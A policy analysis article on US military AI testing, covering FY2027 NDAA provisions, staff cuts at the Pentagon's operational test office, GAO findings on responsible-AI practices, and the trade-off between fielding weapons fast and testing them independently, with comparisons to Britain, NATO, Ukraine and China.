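The value of requiring tests against adaptive adversaries depends on how demanding those tests are. A programme could claim to meet the requirement by using the same three jammers every year. The draft's summary wording does not specify how much time a red team would get or how much access it would have to the finished system.

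The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House bill includes a similar programme to identify, track and fix AI problems from development to operation. The House bill would also create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two bills and finds the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. Both chambers want incident reporting, so it is more likely than most of these provisions to survive their negotiations.

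None of them is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In mid-November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act at the same time as defence spending. No final text had appeared by early December.

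### Cuts at the operational test office

The Senate draft would give new duties to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which has lost most of its staff. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. It reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and oversees tests that the armed services carry out.

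In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the cuts down by area. Land warfare fell from 19 posts to four and has recovered only to five. Cyber assessment fell from ten to five but is back to nine. Hegseth also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and staff told GAO they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Jamming is the most common form of disruption in Ukraine, so this lack of expertise affects the oversight of almost any AI-guided drone.

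The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list because their testing had finished or they had ended or merged with another programme, and DOT&E removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Although the number of programmes fell by 35 percent, the average per post rose to 3.8. It had been 3.0 based on the 89 original posts in GAO's breakdown by area, or 2.1 based on the count of 126. Neither comparison includes the contractors who used to do much of the analysis. Officials also went without the contractor's central store of test data for about two months, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August.

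The office sees even less of the fastest-moving programmes. It oversees only 15 of the roughly 110 that use a streamlined route called the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff warned GAO that the services might choose this route to avoid the operational tests that the law requires for major programmes. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

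GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and DOT&E added units for cyber and space. But GAO also concluded that the lost capacity raises the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify any such weapon, but this is weak evidence of safety because Hegseth cut the posts of the people most likely to document such faults. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare the faults found before and after the cuts.

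### What GAO found in AI projects

GAO's October report examined a different group of officials, those who develop AI and those who promote its responsible use. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of them, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance data. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after fielding. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six nonbinding tenets of responsible AI, which Hegseth's predecessors set out in a 2021 memo.

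The six teams in ten that identified risks had at least looked for them, and they may be in a better position than teams that found none. The three who did not know about monitoring are a clearer cause for concern, because the case for fielding early depends on learning from use. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is very small. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects.

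The Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help these teams, is also small. It sits within the office of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the vacancies, but had done neither by 22 October.

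In August 2025 the Pentagon put its AI office under its research chief; the office had previously reported to the deputy defence secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the office's predecessor, as saying that such a move clearly signals to the force that "This isn't a priority." Supporters called it the next step towards a uniform, AI-first approach. The move's effect on testing is unclear. Closer contact with researchers could improve the methods, but greater distance from the department's leaders makes it harder to stop a programme.

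### The case for speed

Hegseth compares the risk of fielding a faulty weapon with the risk of fighting without it. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In January he added that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

The argument is persuasive where the present method is bad. Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones a day, and new guidance would raise its daily hits from 15 to 40. A 90-day review would then mean 2,250 fewer hits. Soldiers who need those hits to stop an attack are in danger throughout the review, and testers will not count those soldiers in their reports.

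Combat use can also produce evidence that a test range cannot, because a real enemy chooses the jammers, nets and weather, and adapts. A force that flies 1,000 guided drones a day reaches 299 trials in about seven hours, whereas a test team that flies ten a day needs a month. If the guidance cut the brigade's hits from 15 a day to five, its pilots would notice within days and could switch it off.

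The same reasoning works badly for rare faults that do great harm. Suppose the guidance sends one drone in a thousand into a civilian vehicle. At 100 launches a day, the first strike on a civilian vehicle would come after ten days on average, and the brigade would learn of the fault only by killing somebody, if at all. Use also provides little evidence about a system that will face one decisive engagement, such as a ship's missile defence. The case for speed is therefore strongest for cheap weapons that a force uses often, against military targets, with results it can see.

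### The case for independent testing

Advocates of testing argue that untested systems often take longer to become useful. The first Maven algorithms in Somalia reached analysts quickly, but the analysts soon stopped using them. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders restricted automatic fire for every battery. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He argued that testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do, which they need to know to decide when to use it.

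These advocates also want the tester to be independent of the people seeking the weapon. A manufacturer earns money from a sale, and a programme manager's career may depend on fielding the weapon on time. A service's own testers can find a fault without having the authority to get it fixed. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, made this point about the Air Force in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He argued that everyone was more accountable because the press covered DOT&E's annual report and Congress paid attention to it.

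Hegseth's supporters can reply that independence does not make a test realistic. A tester with no stake in a drone can still spend months measuring how it performs against jammers the enemy has stopped using. Independent testers also have their own bias, since they may be blamed for approving a weapon that fails but seldom for delaying one that would have worked. They contribute most by finding faults that makers and users are unlikely to see, such as the failure of a whole group of robot boats at once.

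### Letting operators decide what is trustworthy

Others would give operators the main say in what counts as trustworthy. Operators know the mission, suffer when a weapon fails, and notice problems that a requirement leaves out. For instance, a specification might require 95 percent accuracy when a pilot instead needs a clear sign that the lock has slipped to another vehicle. GAO partly supports this view, having recommended in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies require continuing input from users.

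Operators are much less able to judge rare faults. A pilot who flies 50 missions with a drone that fails once in a hundred missions has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it fail, and may sincerely report that it is reliable. Somebody has to combine the results of many pilots to find the true rate. Operators can also prefer the wrong design, as when participants gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that best reduced over-reliance. Civilians near a target also have a stake in the system's reliability, but nobody asks them to rate it.

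Operators' judgement is therefore good evidence about whether a system is usable and fits the mission, but not about failures that most operators will never encounter.

### The facts that divide the two camps

Much of the disagreement depends on why approval takes so long. If a weapon spends ten months waiting for signatures and two being tested, the Pentagon could remove most of the delay without losing any evidence. The counter-drone memo sets deadlines and bans repeated reviews to reduce this kind of delay. But if trials take up most of the time, fielding the weapon sooner means having less evidence about it.

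GAO has long argued that testers save time when they join a programme early, which should appeal to an administration that wants speed. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations from December 2025, partly accepted five and rejected one. It had addressed none of the 13 by August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

The two camps also make different assumptions about what happens after fielding. Learning from use requires somebody to record the results, find out what was actually there and change the software. A programme that skips a test and then records nothing lacks both the test evidence and the evidence from use. Attack drones usually destroy their own logs, jamming hides their results, and three of GAO's ten officials did not know whether monitoring would continue. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons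 from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

The Pentagon could narrow the remaining dispute by publishing, or at least collecting, better figures on each weapon. These would include the performance of the method the weapon would replace, the time the enemy is likely to take to adapt, and the number of serious faults independent testers found after the maker declared the system ready. Hegseth's cuts would look reasonable if that last number were close to zero across many programmes, but reckless if testers regularly found faults that would have lost a battle. DOT&E's annual reports were the best public source for counting such faults.

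Unclear responsibility is a separate problem that more money for testing would not solve. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said at a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The developer, the AI office, the service's testers and DOT&E can each have evidence about the same system without any of them being responsible for putting it together.

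### Britain, NATO, Ukraine and China

Britain's directive JSP 936 covers AI across defence, so unlike Directive 3000.09 it applies to targeting software as well as weapons. After the Nimrod disaster, Britain also set up an independent regulator for military aviation. The regulator can examine whether a drone is safe to fly, but it doesn't cover software in a headquarters.

NATO's members agreed in 2021 that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life. However, the alliance depends heavily on its members' own testers, and it can buy systems quickly. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven Smart System about six months after setting out the requirement. Good evidence from one member may not apply to another with different data and differently trained staff.

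Ukraine comes closest to letting operators judge systems by how they perform in use. Units earn points for strikes they can show on video and spend them on equipment of their choice through an online market run by Brave1, a government technology body. A maker whose drones keep missing can lose customers within weeks. This is a fast and fairly reliable test of whether a drone hits a target, but it covers only what the video shows, and rewarding hits gives units little reason to report a strike on the wrong target. Ukraine also accepts risks because its alternative is often to fight with drones that jamming defeats, whereas a force at peace has more time and less justification for taking the same risks.

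China publishes much less about how it tests military AI, but some of its specialists have doubts about the technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found defence writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems at all. These doubts weaken the argument that rivals will gain an advantage simply by fielding first, since an unreliable system can harm the army that fields it, but they do not show that China will wait. The articles are also older than today's models, and writers who stress a weakness may be hoping for money to fix it.
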